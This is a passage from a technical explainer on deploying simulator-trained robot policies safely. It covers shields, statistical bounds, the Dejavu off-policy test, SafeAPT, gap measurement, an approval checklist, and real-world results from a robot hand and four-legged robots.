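| 5 hazards | 8 | 863 | 91 | 96 |
| 8 hazards and 8 movable vases | 25 | 537 | 286 | 859 |

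Random noise worked very well in the easiest environment. In the two harder ones, no guide met the limit in the worst case at any noise level Zubia et al. tried, so the theorem's condition did not hold there. They trained only one batch of guides, which they caution is too few to say which noise level is best.

A guide can be useful even if it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. In the middle environment, students trained under two different guides on the hardest combination, 1.5 times the mass and half the friction. With the robust guide, the student had almost no excess cost from the start of training and did much better than with Yang and colleagues' original guide. But some guides that were robust on their own protected their students badly. In the extreme case, a guide that never moves is safe almost anywhere but has nothing to teach.

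### Adding a shield

A shield overrides the policy when the next action looks dangerous, without changing the policy itself. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) built one for a robot that navigates buildings by camera. They trained a performance policy to reach the goal and a backup policy solely to avoid failure.

The backup policy comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method for working out from which situations a system can still avoid disaster. Instead of adding up costs, it looks at the worst moment of a run. In its simplest form,

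$$V(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\ \min_a V(s')\Big\},$$

where *g* is negative while the robot is clear of obstacles and positive when it has hit one, and *s′* is the state that follows action *a*. If *g* measures distance in metres, a value of −0.3 means that the robot can stay at least 0.3 m away from everything from now on, provided it does its best to. A network called the safety critic learns to estimate this value. When the estimate rises above a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers the robot away.

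Unlike a limit on average cost, this suits hazards that must not occur even once.

Hsu and colleagues put an intermediate stage, the Lab, between the simulator and the real world. The Lab is more realistic than the first simulator, and safety matters more there, so the shield is active while the robot explores. As and colleagues describe this stage as fine-tuning in a high-fidelity simulator, although a physical laboratory would also fit the description. Running such a simulator takes a lot of computation. As a second simulator, the Lab can correct errors in the first only where it is more accurate.

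Before the move from Lab to reality, Hsu and colleagues calculate a statistical guarantee with a method called PAC-Bayes Control. They train a whole distribution of policies, from which the robot draws one, and test it in *N* environments. One standard bound of this kind, which holds with probability 1 − *p*, is

$$\text{true success}\ \ge\ \text{observed success}-\sqrt{\frac{K+\ln(2\sqrt N/p)}{2N}} .$$

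*K* measures how far training has moved the distribution from one that engineers fixed in advance. The bound includes *K* because a distribution that has adapted closely to the test environments may do worse in new ones. With *K* = 5, *p* = 0.01 and 1,000 environments, the bound subtracts 8 percentage points from the observed success rate, so an observed rate of 95% guarantees 87%. With 100 environments, it subtracts 25 points, so the same observed rate guarantees only 70%.

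*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports guarantees of 70% to 90% for performance and safety in unseen environments. These are useful for an indoor robot, but even a 90% guarantee allows failure in one building out of ten. The guarantees also assume that new environments come from the same distribution as those in the Lab. This is reasonable for a new arrangement of furniture, but a floor more slippery than any in the Lab falls outside that distribution.

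Hsu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces and reported strong generalization. Ten spaces are a fair check that the approach works at all, but too few to confirm the percentages, since even a robot that succeeded in all ten might fail in one in four such spaces.

### When the shield shares the policy's mistake

A shield may be a weak second line of defence if it comes from the same wrong simulator as the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous choice in 1 of every 100 situations, and the shield misses 1 in 100 of those choices when its mistakes are independent of the policy's. The two then fail together once in 10,000 situations. With a shared simulator error, they may fail together as often as once in 100, because the shield can miss the same dangers as the policy.

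Suppose the simulator gives every road a friction of 0.9. The policy learns to brake 5.7 m before an obstacle at 10 m/s, and the shield, which uses the same physics, intervenes only if the car gets closer than that. On a wet road with a friction of 0.4, the car needs 12.7 m to stop. The policy brakes too late, the shield doesn't make it brake sooner, and the car hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s.

Modern tools make this dependence easy to overlook. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes software for small grid worlds, including one where the agent walks along a slippery cliff above lava. Once, before training, the software automatically builds a mathematical model of the environment, calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever landing in the lava, and uses a threshold on such probabilities to decide which actions to block. The user never has to look at the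 model, which is right by construction for the grid world. If engineers used the same approach for a real robot, and a step with a 1% risk in the model had a 3% risk in reality, a shield with a 2% threshold would always allow that step.

The paper also says that a shielded agent has the advantage of being able to focus on learning its task instead of learning to avoid danger by trial and error. This makes learning faster, but an agent that never had to learn to avoid danger may not avoid it if the shield is wrong.

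Engineers can reduce the dependence by building the shield from different information. A stopping distance measured on the real car would not share the simulator's errors about the brakes. They can also give the shield more pessimistic numbers than the policy. With an assumed friction of 0.4, the shield will intervene at 12.7 m, which is early enough on the wet road, but on a dry road it will repeatedly interrupt a policy that was already driving safely.

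### Becoming less cautious with experience

All of these methods fix the level of caution before the machine starts work, when engineers know least about the conditions it will meet. Han and Feng's method starts with a high level of caution and lowers it as the machine learns about its surroundings.

The system has two parts, an encoder and a policy. The encoder is a network that uses recent steps to estimate what kind of environment the machine is in. Each step yields a Gaussian estimate, and multiplying these together gives a narrower Gaussian. If each had a standard deviation of 1, the product of 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy receives the combined estimate, so it can choose different actions on wet and dry roads.

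The other part predicts the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. A risk level η between 0 and 1 sets how much of that distribution counts. At η = 0 all outcomes count, and at η = 0.9 only the worst tenth do. Suppose overtaking costs 2 nine times out of ten and 12 the tenth time, while staying behind always costs 4. Overtaking costs 3 on average, so the car overtakes at η = 0. At η = 0.9 only the 12 counts, so the car stays behind.

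Han and Feng prove that without this extra caution, the real cost is at most

$$d+L_c\,\epsilon(N),$$

where *L_c* now measures how strongly the cost depends on the encoder's estimate, and ε(*N*) is the average error of that estimate after *N* real steps. The policy therefore meets its limit if the extra caution lowers the cost by at least *L_c*ε(*N*). If *L_c* is 20 and the error is 0.1, the caution has to save 2 units of cost. Once the error has halved, it only has to save 1, and η can come down.

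The method was tested only in simulation, in environments that differed from the training ones to varying degrees. Its average cost was 8.9 in the navigation task, against a limit of 10, and 16.8 in the driving task, against a limit of 20. Without the adjustable caution, the cost in the navigation task started above the limit and fell as the estimate improved. This is good evidence that the caution matters most at the beginning.

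The theory is also weakest at the beginning. Han and Feng prove that a safe value of η exists once the machine has collected enough real steps, but not that one exists from the first step. They also assume that the real environment falls within the range of the training simulators, although their tests went beyond that range.

The schedule for lowering η comes from simulation and depends on how many steps the machine has taken. It is sound if real steps are as informative as simulated ones. An hour of gentle driving reveals almost nothing about hard braking, but by then the schedule may already have made the car drive less cautiously. A safer rule would lower η only after the machine has collected evidence about the particular hazard.

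The method also assumes that the environment stays the same during deployment. Han and Feng suggest adding a detector for sudden changes, such as from dry to icy pavement. Without one, a policy that had become less conservative on dry pavement would still be using its dry-pavement estimate when the car reached the ice, and would not be conservative enough.

### What caution costs

Han and Feng's navigation test allows a direct comparison of several methods on the same task:

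| Method | Reward | Cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one standard simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 |
| Domain randomization | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| Adversarial training on disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 |

Here, caution reduced the reward by about half. Han and Feng also saw SPiDR's robot sometimes stop completely to avoid any cost. The adversarial method shows that a policy can be timid without being safe. It did badly on both reward and safety, perhaps because it trained the policy to handle errors in what the robot sees, which may not have been the main difficulty in the new environments.

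How much reward a policy loses by being cautious depends on the task as much as on the method. On the real race car, caution improved the reward because driving more slowly was a better way to reach the goal. When hazards lie between the robot and its goal, staying away from them means doing less of the job. A shield can lose less reward in such cases because it leaves the policy's actions unchanged until it intervenes, although in a crowded space it may intervene constantly.

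### When no policy is cautious enough

Sometimes no policy meets the limit once engineers have added the penalty or widened the uncertainty set. SPiDR's guarantee assumes that this doesn't happen. If it does, the only options, according to As and colleagues, are to improve the simulator or to learn in the real world with a method designed for safe exploration.

Engineers should first check whether a policy that meets the limit exists but the training algorithm failed to find it. The algorithm failed on the race car with a limit of 0, and As and colleagues note that such algorithms generally struggle with zero limits. A quick test is to try a policy that barely moves. If it meets the limit, a solution exists, though it may not be a useful one.

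If there really is no such policy, engineers can lower λ or shrink the uncertainty set until one appears. Zubia et al. similarly suggest looking for the largest distance δ over which a safe policy can be found. This is reasonable if engineers treat the result as a limit on the conditions the policy can handle. For example, a vehicle that is safe down to a friction of 0.3 can work on roads that never get more slippery than that. But if engineers shrink the set and still send the vehicle out on the same icy roads, the danger remains and they no longer have a warning of it.

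Better measurements can legitimately shrink the set. If tests show that friction on a delivery route never falls below 0.4, engineers don't have to plan for 0.1. Changing the task can also help. At a friction of 0.1, a vehicle needs 51 m to stop from 36 km/h but only 12.7 m from 18 km/h. Engineers could therefore halve its speed in freezing weather, or exclude freezing weather from its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to operate) and keep it in the depot.

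Zubia et al. also point out that the agent in their tasks can always choose an action with zero cost, which amounts to doing nothing. That is a good last resort for a small robot among vases, but a car on a motorway has no such action, since stopping in a live lane can itself cause a crash. If engineers can find neither a useful policy nor a harmless way to stop, they should keep the machine out of service.

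## Deciding whether a simulator-trained policy may be deployed

After a policy meets its cost limit in the simulator, someone still has to decide whether to deploy it in the real world. Tangri and Calliess say this decision currently rests either on unquantified judgment or on real-world trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt. A small number of trials proves little about whether the policy is safe.

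### What a few clean trials prove

If a policy fails in a share *p* of all trials, the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

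A robot that falls in 45% of its runs will still complete five runs in a row about one time in twenty. After a large number *n* of trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so these trials cannot rule out an average of three failures in the next *n*. A company that has made 300 deliveries without a failure should therefore be prepared for three failures in the next 300. If one of the first 300 had failed, the bound would be 1.6% instead of 1.0%.

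The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. Suppose one floor in five is too slippery for a robot, and engineers run all 50 trials on the same laboratory floor. They have an 80% chance of picking a floor that isn't too slippery, where the robot may never fall. They would then have a lot of evidence about that floor and very little about the others.

If human drivers cause one death per 160 million km (100 million miles), a driverless fleet has to cover about 480 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 40 km/h would need almost 14 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 760 million km. Kalra and Paddock made this kind of argument in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016). In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao,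 Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues put the distance needed at millions or billions of miles and warn that the usual calculations assume a constant failure rate, which may not hold when engineers update the software. Strictly speaking, each new policy has to start the count again from zero.

A simulator such as Gigaflow can cover these distances in days, but its kilometres only limit the failure rate inside the simulator.

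Engineers need fewer trials if they already have good reasons to trust the policy. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the policy has a defect that makes it fail in 1% of trips, and that without the defect it never fails. After 100 clean trips, the chance of the defect falls to 3.9%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 27%. The result depends heavily on the starting belief, which is hard to justify for a new kind of machine. Zhao and colleagues describe a more careful version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the beliefs they can support and then accept the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

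### Testing a candidate on the old policy's records

Dejavu is Tangri and Calliess's cycle of training, freezing and testing candidate policies. Each candidate starts its simulated training from the baseline policy and needs no real trials before approval. The test instead uses recorded runs of the baseline, which add no risk if the baseline is already in use. It reweights the costs in those records to estimate the candidate's average cost and compute an upper bound on it. If the bound is within the cost limit, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise, the engineers record more runs, up to a fixed number. If the candidate still fails, they reject it and train another.

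The reweighting works because both policies choose their actions with known probabilities. For example, when a car catches up with a slower one, the baseline policy might overtake 20% of the time and the candidate 40%. Each recorded overtaking then counts double, and each recorded decision to stay behind counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. If overtaking has an average penalty of 5 and staying behind has none, 100 recorded situations with 20 overtakings have a total penalty of 100. Reweighting raises the total to 200, or 2 per situation, which is the candidate's expected penalty (0.4 × 5).

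In a run with many steps, the weights multiply. For a baseline policy π and a candidate π′, the reweighted cost of a run of *H* steps is

$$X=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\right)c_t .$$

The simulator does not appear in this formula. A bad simulator produces bad candidates, which the test should reject, so the engineers waste recorded runs but don't take on more risk. This is the method's main attraction. The bounds based on the size of the reality gap become useless when the gap is large or unknown, but Dejavu doesn't need to estimate the gap.

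The multiplication is also the method's main difficulty. A run in which the car overtakes ten times in a row gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while one in which it stays behind ten times gets only 0.06. The baseline policy overtakes ten times in a row only once in about ten million sequences of ten decisions, so the records will almost certainly contain no example. If they did contain one, it would dominate the estimate.

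Tangri and Calliess address this by penalizing the candidate during training for departing from the baseline policy and by capping the accumulated weight, at about 2.7 in their experiments. A weight of 1.001 at each of 1,000 steps is enough to reach that cap. Weights above and below 1 partly cancel, so the two policies can differ by more than this at individual steps, but the candidate still has to stay fairly close to the baseline. A large improvement therefore has to be made through a series of small ones, each tested separately.

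### A bound that allows repeated checking

Engineers want to check the bound as the records come in and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary statistical test isn't valid when used this way. If a single test has a 5% chance of a false pass and engineers repeat it after every batch, the overall chance rises above 5%, because each check gives a candidate that should fail another opportunity to pass by luck.

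Dejavu's bound holds at every stopping time. It works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and keeps betting that the candidate's cost is below the limit. After run *n*, the capital is

$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

*Y* is the reweighted cost of the run and *m* is the cost limit, both divided by the largest reweighted cost that a run could have. The gambler has to choose the stake λ before seeing the run. A run below the limit increases the capital and a run above it reduces the capital. If the candidate's true average cost equals the limit, the bets are fair, and if it is higher, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting goes on. Dejavu promotes the candidate when the capital gets there. (The method also makes a small allowance for costs after the end of the recorded run.)

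One of Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks shows how much data this takes. A simulated running robot has a cost limit of 5, and its largest possible reweighted cost is about 272. In the first test α is about 1.9%, so the capital has to grow 53-fold. A run without any cost raises it by less than 1%, so even a candidate that never incurs a cost needs about 430 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. By their formula, a candidate whose true cost is 2 needs at least 700 runs on average, and one whose true cost is 4 needs at least 2,100. They allow only 1,024 new runs for each test, so Dejavu will refuse many safe candidates.

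The test needs even more data when it must account for rare disasters. In the earlier delivery vehicle example, a fatal collision had a cost of 1,000 and the limit was 0.1 per trip. Even if the candidate never hurt anyone and all the weights were 1, the same formula would require about 80,000 recorded trips.

Lowering the permitted chance of error requires comparatively few extra runs. Reducing it by a factor of 75 would only about double the number of runs in the first test, because the capital grows exponentially when the candidate is good.

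### Making the error budget last

A small fixed chance of error at each update adds up, so Tangri and Calliess limit the total chance of error over the system's life. In their experiments, they allow 7.5% for false promotions and 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was never safe. They divide the 7.5% among successive updates in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, so the total chance of error stays within 10% after any number of updates.

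The shares soon become tiny if they are released in this simple way. The hundredth is 0.0007%, so the capital would have to grow about 135,000-fold to pass. Dejavu slows this decline by carrying forward the error allowance of a test that promotes a candidate. If the candidate is safe, the test has made no false promotion, so its allowance is still available for the next one. If the candidate is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. In an unbroken series of promotions, the allowance for each test approaches about 4.8% instead of zero.

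After a refusal, the engineers can test the next candidate on the same records. To keep these retests valid, Dejavu reserves part of each share for them and fixes their allowances before any of the records come in. The engineers must not use the records, or the results of earlier tests on them, to train or choose the next candidate. Otherwise they could keep adjusting candidates until one happened to suit those runs.

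The 10% is the chance that at least one policy in the series exceeds its average cost limit. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that occasionally bumps a shelf, but it is far too high for a car. Engineers can choose a lower probability.

### What the experiments and the assumptions support

The three benchmarks are all simulated. Tangri and Calliess trained candidates in one simulator and used a second, harder one as the real world. The benchmarks were the running robot, a robot that must reach a goal among 16 hazards, and an agent that must cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid. In the training version of the lake, the agent's moves succeeded half the time, and in the "real" version only 30–40% of the time. In the "real" hazard task, the robot's motors were stronger than in training and responded one step late.

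Over 20 repetitions of each benchmark, Dejavu stayed within its permitted rate of unsafe deployments and gained more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, an older method with a similar test, was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the limit. SPiDR was safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. It used no "real" data in the main comparison, but Tangri and Calliess had first tuned its penalty with trials in each "real" environment and did not count those trials.

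Twenty repetitions are too few to confirm a 10% lifetime error rate. Even if none of the 20 had gone wrong, the true rate could be as high as 14%. The safety claim therefore depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

One of these assumptions, that the accumulated weights never reach the cap, did not fully hold in the experiments. Capping a weight makes the candidate's estimated cost too low. Tangri and Calliess check for this with the share of the total weight that remains after capping, which is 1 if the assumption holds. This share averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard task and 0.98 for the lake. If 20% of the weight were missing at every step, the running robot's true cost could exceed the estimate by up to 20, four times its limit. An error that large would require all the missing weight to belong to steps with the maximum cost, and the results suggest that the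 real error was much smaller. Still, anyone who relies on the guarantee should look at this share first.

Dejavu also assumes that the recorded runs are independent and start from the same range of situations, and that the real world doesn't change. A robot that works all day without being reset starts each task where the last one ended, so its runs aren't independent. Tangri and Calliess leave both problems to future work, along with the amount of data required. The running robot used an average of 9.6 million "real" steps, or 11 days of continuous operation at ten steps a second. A fleet could collect that in an afternoon, but a laboratory with one robot might struggle to collect it at all.

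### Trying simulator-trained policies with care

Dejavu needs a baseline policy that already performs the task. Without one, engineers have to try something new on the real machine. SafeAPT, a method by Kaushik and colleagues, helps them choose what to try.

The algorithm begins in the simulator with a large collection of policies, each for a different result. For a robot arm that hits an ice-hockey puck across a table, each policy sends the puck to a different place. The algorithm tests every policy under varied conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and scores the policy by how safe it is in the worst condition. When two policies produce the same result, the algorithm keeps the safer one.

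On the real robot, SafeAPT uses two statistical models, one for reward and one for safety. Both start from the simulated results, and every real trial corrects them. The safety model gives each policy a predicted safety score μ and an uncertainty σ, and SafeAPT tries a policy only if

$$\mu-\kappa\sigma\ge\text{safety limit}.$$

Among the policies that qualify, it picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward. In the puck task, the safety score is the puck's smallest distance from the table's edge, and the lower limit is 10 cm. A policy with a predicted distance of 16 cm and an uncertainty of 5 cm qualifies at κ = 1 but not at κ = 2.

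If the safety model is accurate, the chance of a violation in any one trial is at most 16% at κ = 1 and 2.3% at κ = 2. Over fifteen independent trials with a 2.3% risk each, the chance of at least one violation rises to 29%.

Kaushik and colleagues ran the puck task with SafeAPT on a real arm eight times, with up to 15 trials each time, and recorded no violations. When they switched off the correction of the safety model and relied on the simulated safety scores, violations averaged 4.4 per experiment. Every policy in the collection had been chosen for its safety in the worst simulated conditions, so simulated safety clearly failed to transfer. In simulated tests with a jointed arm that had to avoid four forbidden regions, SafeAPT still averaged 0.33 violations per 20 trials.

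Eight experiments without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 31%. That risk was acceptable in this task because a violation only meant that the puck came too close to the edge. The method suits machines whose first mistakes do little harm. It is less suitable for a lorry's first trial on a public road, because the safety model has no real data at that point and depends on the simulator.

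### Measuring the gap on the machine

Engineers can also measure how far the real machine departs from the model and include that error in the simulated tests. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this for small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium and for a four-legged robot. They modelled each robot very simply, as something that moves forward and turns.

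The researchers sent the robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its actual movement with the model's prediction. They repeated this many times and took the largest error as their estimate of the gap. By the trial-count formula, 600 measurements gave them 95% confidence that the error would stay below this value in at least 99.5% of similar measurements. For the four-legged robot, they took 100 measurements, which gave the same confidence for at least 97% of similar measurements.

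They then added random errors of up to this size to every simulation step and looked for a controller that succeeded on at least 99% of random obstacle courses, again with 95% confidence. On the real machines, the chosen controllers completed all 40 further runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one, without any adjustment. These runs alone put upper bounds of 7% and 26% on the failure rates. The 99% figure comes from the simulation, so its reliability for the real robots depends on how well the simulation, with the added errors, represents them.

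That link is weak partly because the measured gap covers only one step at a time. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the gap, a run of 200 steps has a 63% chance of exceeding it at least once. This need not cause a crash, but the 99% no longer carries over directly. The simulation also draws its errors at random, while real errors are often in the same direction. If nothing corrects them, a hundred random errors of up to 1 cm to the left or right typically add up to about 6 cm, whereas a wheel that pulls the robot 1 cm to the left at every step takes it a metre off course.

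The gap also depends on the environment. A related method in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) could distinguish between environments by the size of the gap it measured, so a gap measured on a laboratory floor shouldn't be used to approve a robot for walking on gravel.

A single bound for the whole machine is also wasteful, because it has to be large enough for the worst situation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the bound vary with the machine's state and the command it receives, so a robot can have a smaller margin when moving straight than when turning. But the paper compares a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator and assumes that the simulator is close to reality. Its bound also covers only the simulator's average response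 to a command, not every individual response.

Sangeerth and colleagues give a good reason to account for randomness. An earlier method of this kind assumed that the detailed simulator always responds to a command in the same way. They ran a controller designed on that assumption 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with realistic random variation, and it collided in 44 runs. At that rate, someone who ran it ten times would have a 64% chance of seeing no collision.

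### Why passing many scenarios leaves the risk unknown

Developers of driverless cars largely avoid the mileage problem by testing the cars in selected scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. This reveals dangerous behaviour much faster than ordinary road driving does. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a car can pass a vast number of scenarios without anyone knowing how often it will fail in service.

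The missing information is how common each kind of scenario is. If θᵢ is the failure rate in scenarios of type *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of real driving that consists of such scenarios, the overall failure rate is

$$\theta=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i .$$

The same test results can imply different overall failure rates in different places. Suppose a car fails in 0.01% of ordinary following, 0.1% of merges and 5% of night-time encounters with pedestrians. It would fail about once in 4,200 scenarios in a town where those situations make up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of its driving, but about once in 840 in a city where they make up 88%, 10% and 2%.

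Testing the car in every type of scenario shows little about how often it fails in each. If the car passes a single test of a given type, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for that type is still 95%, which is too high to provide any assurance.

Finding and fixing many faults is weak evidence of safety too. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could fix many such faults and barely improve safety.

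Whether scenario tests or random samples of real driving find the important faults sooner depends on how common the situations with faults are. Suppose engineers can run 1,000 tests and have 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault, which appears in 10% of scenarios of a single type. Ten tests of each type have a 35% chance of missing it. If that type makes up 0.1% of real driving, 1,000 random samples have a 90% chance of missing the fault, so the scenario tests are much better. If that type makes up 20% of real driving, the fault is more dangerous, and random sampling is practically certain to find it, while the scenario tests still have a 35% chance of missing it.

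### How well the simulator predicts the failure rate

Scenario tests mostly run in simulators, so Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Engineers estimate the failure rate from real scenarios and again from simulated ones. The simulator passes if

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta_{\text{sim}}-\hat\theta_{\text{real}}|<\epsilon\big)>1-\alpha ,$$

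where ε is the difference they are willing to tolerate and α the permitted chance of a larger one.

In Zhao and colleagues' invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want to be 95% confident that the two rates agree within 2 percentage points. They can be only 83% confident, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%, still too low. The engineers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%). With this result, the simulator just passes.

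Zhao and colleagues then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a failure rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval describes the simulator, not the real car, and the simulator has been shown to agree with reality only to within 2 percentage points. The original real-world estimate of 3.4% lies outside the interval. The extra simulations make the estimate more precise but no more reliable. They say that properly combining the simulated and real evidence requires a further statistical model, which they leave for future work.

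The measure is least useful for the worst accidents. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly contain no crashes. The two estimates then match, even if the simulator leaves out the cause of the crashes. Near misses are common enough to compare, but they are a good substitute for crashes only if they have the same causes. Two failure rates can also agree when the failures themselves are different. Engineers can detect this by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a test track.

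Zhao and colleagues would also treat missing a real hazard differently from simulating a failure that never happens on the road, because the first can kill someone and the second wastes some engineering time.

### A checklist for approval

Someone deciding whether to approve a simulator-trained policy can go through these steps in order. The early ones take little effort, and a failure at any of them makes the later ones pointless.

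1. **Fix the claim before looking at results.** Write down which harms count, how much of each is tolerable, where and when the machine will operate, and what chance of being wrong is acceptable. For harms that must hardly ever happen, set a limit on their frequency as well as on average cost.
2. **Look for what the simulator leaves out.** Compare it with accident reports and the recordings of similar machines. If a plausible disaster cannot occur in the simulator, no simulated result counts as evidence about it.
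3. **Ask for real measurements of the simulator's errors.** They should come from the intended surroundings and include the manoeuvres that matter in an emergency, such as hard braking.
4. **Read the worst results.** Check the most dangerous runs and the least favourable simulators separately, and have someone watch the highest-scoring runs for behaviour that could not work in reality.
5. **Check the backup.** Find out whether the shield relies on the same simulator as the policy, and whether the machine has a way to stop that is safe where it will be used.
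6. **Use the baseline policy's records if there are any.** Run a test such as Dejavu's before the candidate acts. Confirm that nobody used those records to choose the candidate, that they come from current conditions, and that capping the weights removed almost nothing.
7. **Count the independent real trials.** Calculate 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) from the clean ones and compare it with the limit from step 1. If the bound is too high, the choices are more trials, other evidence strong enough to make up the difference, or a refusal.
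8. **Approve a first stage that is small enough to go wrong.** After *n* clean trials, another *n* could bring three failures. If three would be intolerable, make the stage shorter, lower the speed or keep a person ready to take over.
9. **Decide in advance what will end the approval.** Name the events and changes in conditions that will take the machine out of service, and the person who has the authority to do it. Treat every new version of the policy as a new candidate and begin again at step 1.

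## What happens when simulator-trained robots meet the real world

Simulator-trained policies have done both very well and very badly on real robots. One controlled a four-legged robot on a 2.2 km mountain hike without a fall. Another, for a robot hand, averaged 42.5 consecutive successes in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand.

### OpenAI's robot hand

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports tests of several policies on a task in which the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

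| Randomization ranges in training | Average targets reached in simulation | Average targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by engineers | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

For the automatic ranges, training began with a single simulator, and a program widened the ranges as the policy improved.

OpenAI gave the policy with the engineers' ranges and the one with large automatic ranges the same amount of training. The engineers' ranges led to a slightly higher score in simulation, but the automatic ones led to a score five times as high on the real hand. Anyone who had chosen between these two policies by their simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. The simulated test drew its conditions from the engineers' ranges, so it favoured the policy that had trained on them. (The policy with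 the largest ranges also trained for much longer, so the ranges may not explain all of its advantage.)

A frozen policy's performance can also decline over time. One of OpenAI's older policies had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand, but it averaged only 4.0 when the researchers ran it again for this paper. They attributed the drop to changes they had made to the equipment and the simulator, though only the equipment changes could have affected the real hand.

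OpenAI then gave the hand a Rubik's Cube and a fixed sequence of 43 moves: 26 turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. The researchers relied on automatic randomization instead of calibrating the simulated cube's physics. Training took several months and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. With sensors inside the cube measuring the angles of its faces, the best policy completed the whole sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway twice and never finished.

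A 20% success rate over 43 moves corresponds to a success rate of about 96% per move, since 0.963⁴³ is about 0.2. A hand can therefore succeed at most moves and still usually fail the task. To finish 99 sequences out of 100, it could fail no more than about once in 4,300 moves.

The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial. The researchers think the policy, which has a memory, had not yet gathered enough information about how that particular cube moved. Failures were also most common at the start of their simulated tests. Extra caution that fades with experience, as in Han and Feng's method, would suit this kind of failure.

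### Four-legged robots outdoors

Researchers at ETH Zurich had much better results outdoors, although their simulators left out most of what the robots encountered there. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on rigid simulated hills and steps. A teacher policy learned to walk there using exact data on the ground's shape and friction. A student policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's joint and motion sensors. Random forces pushed the robot during training, and a program adjusted the terrain to keep it difficult but passable.

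The real ANYmal walked through mud, snow, rubble and thick vegetation, none of which the simulator contained. The controller also drove two ANYmals through four 60-minute missions without a failure in an underground search contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency. The robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its total weight, which the researchers had never simulated. A policy can therefore keep working when conditions leave the randomization range. The random pushes probably helped the robot handle the load, since pushes and unexpected loads both upset a robot's balance.

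In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the ground around it, built from cameras or a laser scanner. In training, they randomized the masses of the robot's body and legs and its starting posture and speed, pushed it at random and sometimes made its feet slippery. They also added ordinary noise to the map in 60% of training runs and large height errors in 30%, and made it practically useless in the other 10%.

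ANYmal finished the mountain hike in 78 minutes, with stops to reattach a shoe and change batteries. Four of the robots covered more than 1,700 m in DARPA's underground contest without falling, and Miki and colleagues report no falls in any deployment. The robot managed two stairs with its sensors covered, which training with useless maps had prepared it to do. In ten trials at each height, it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm. It hesitated in front of steps higher than 32 cm because they had led to high penalties in training.

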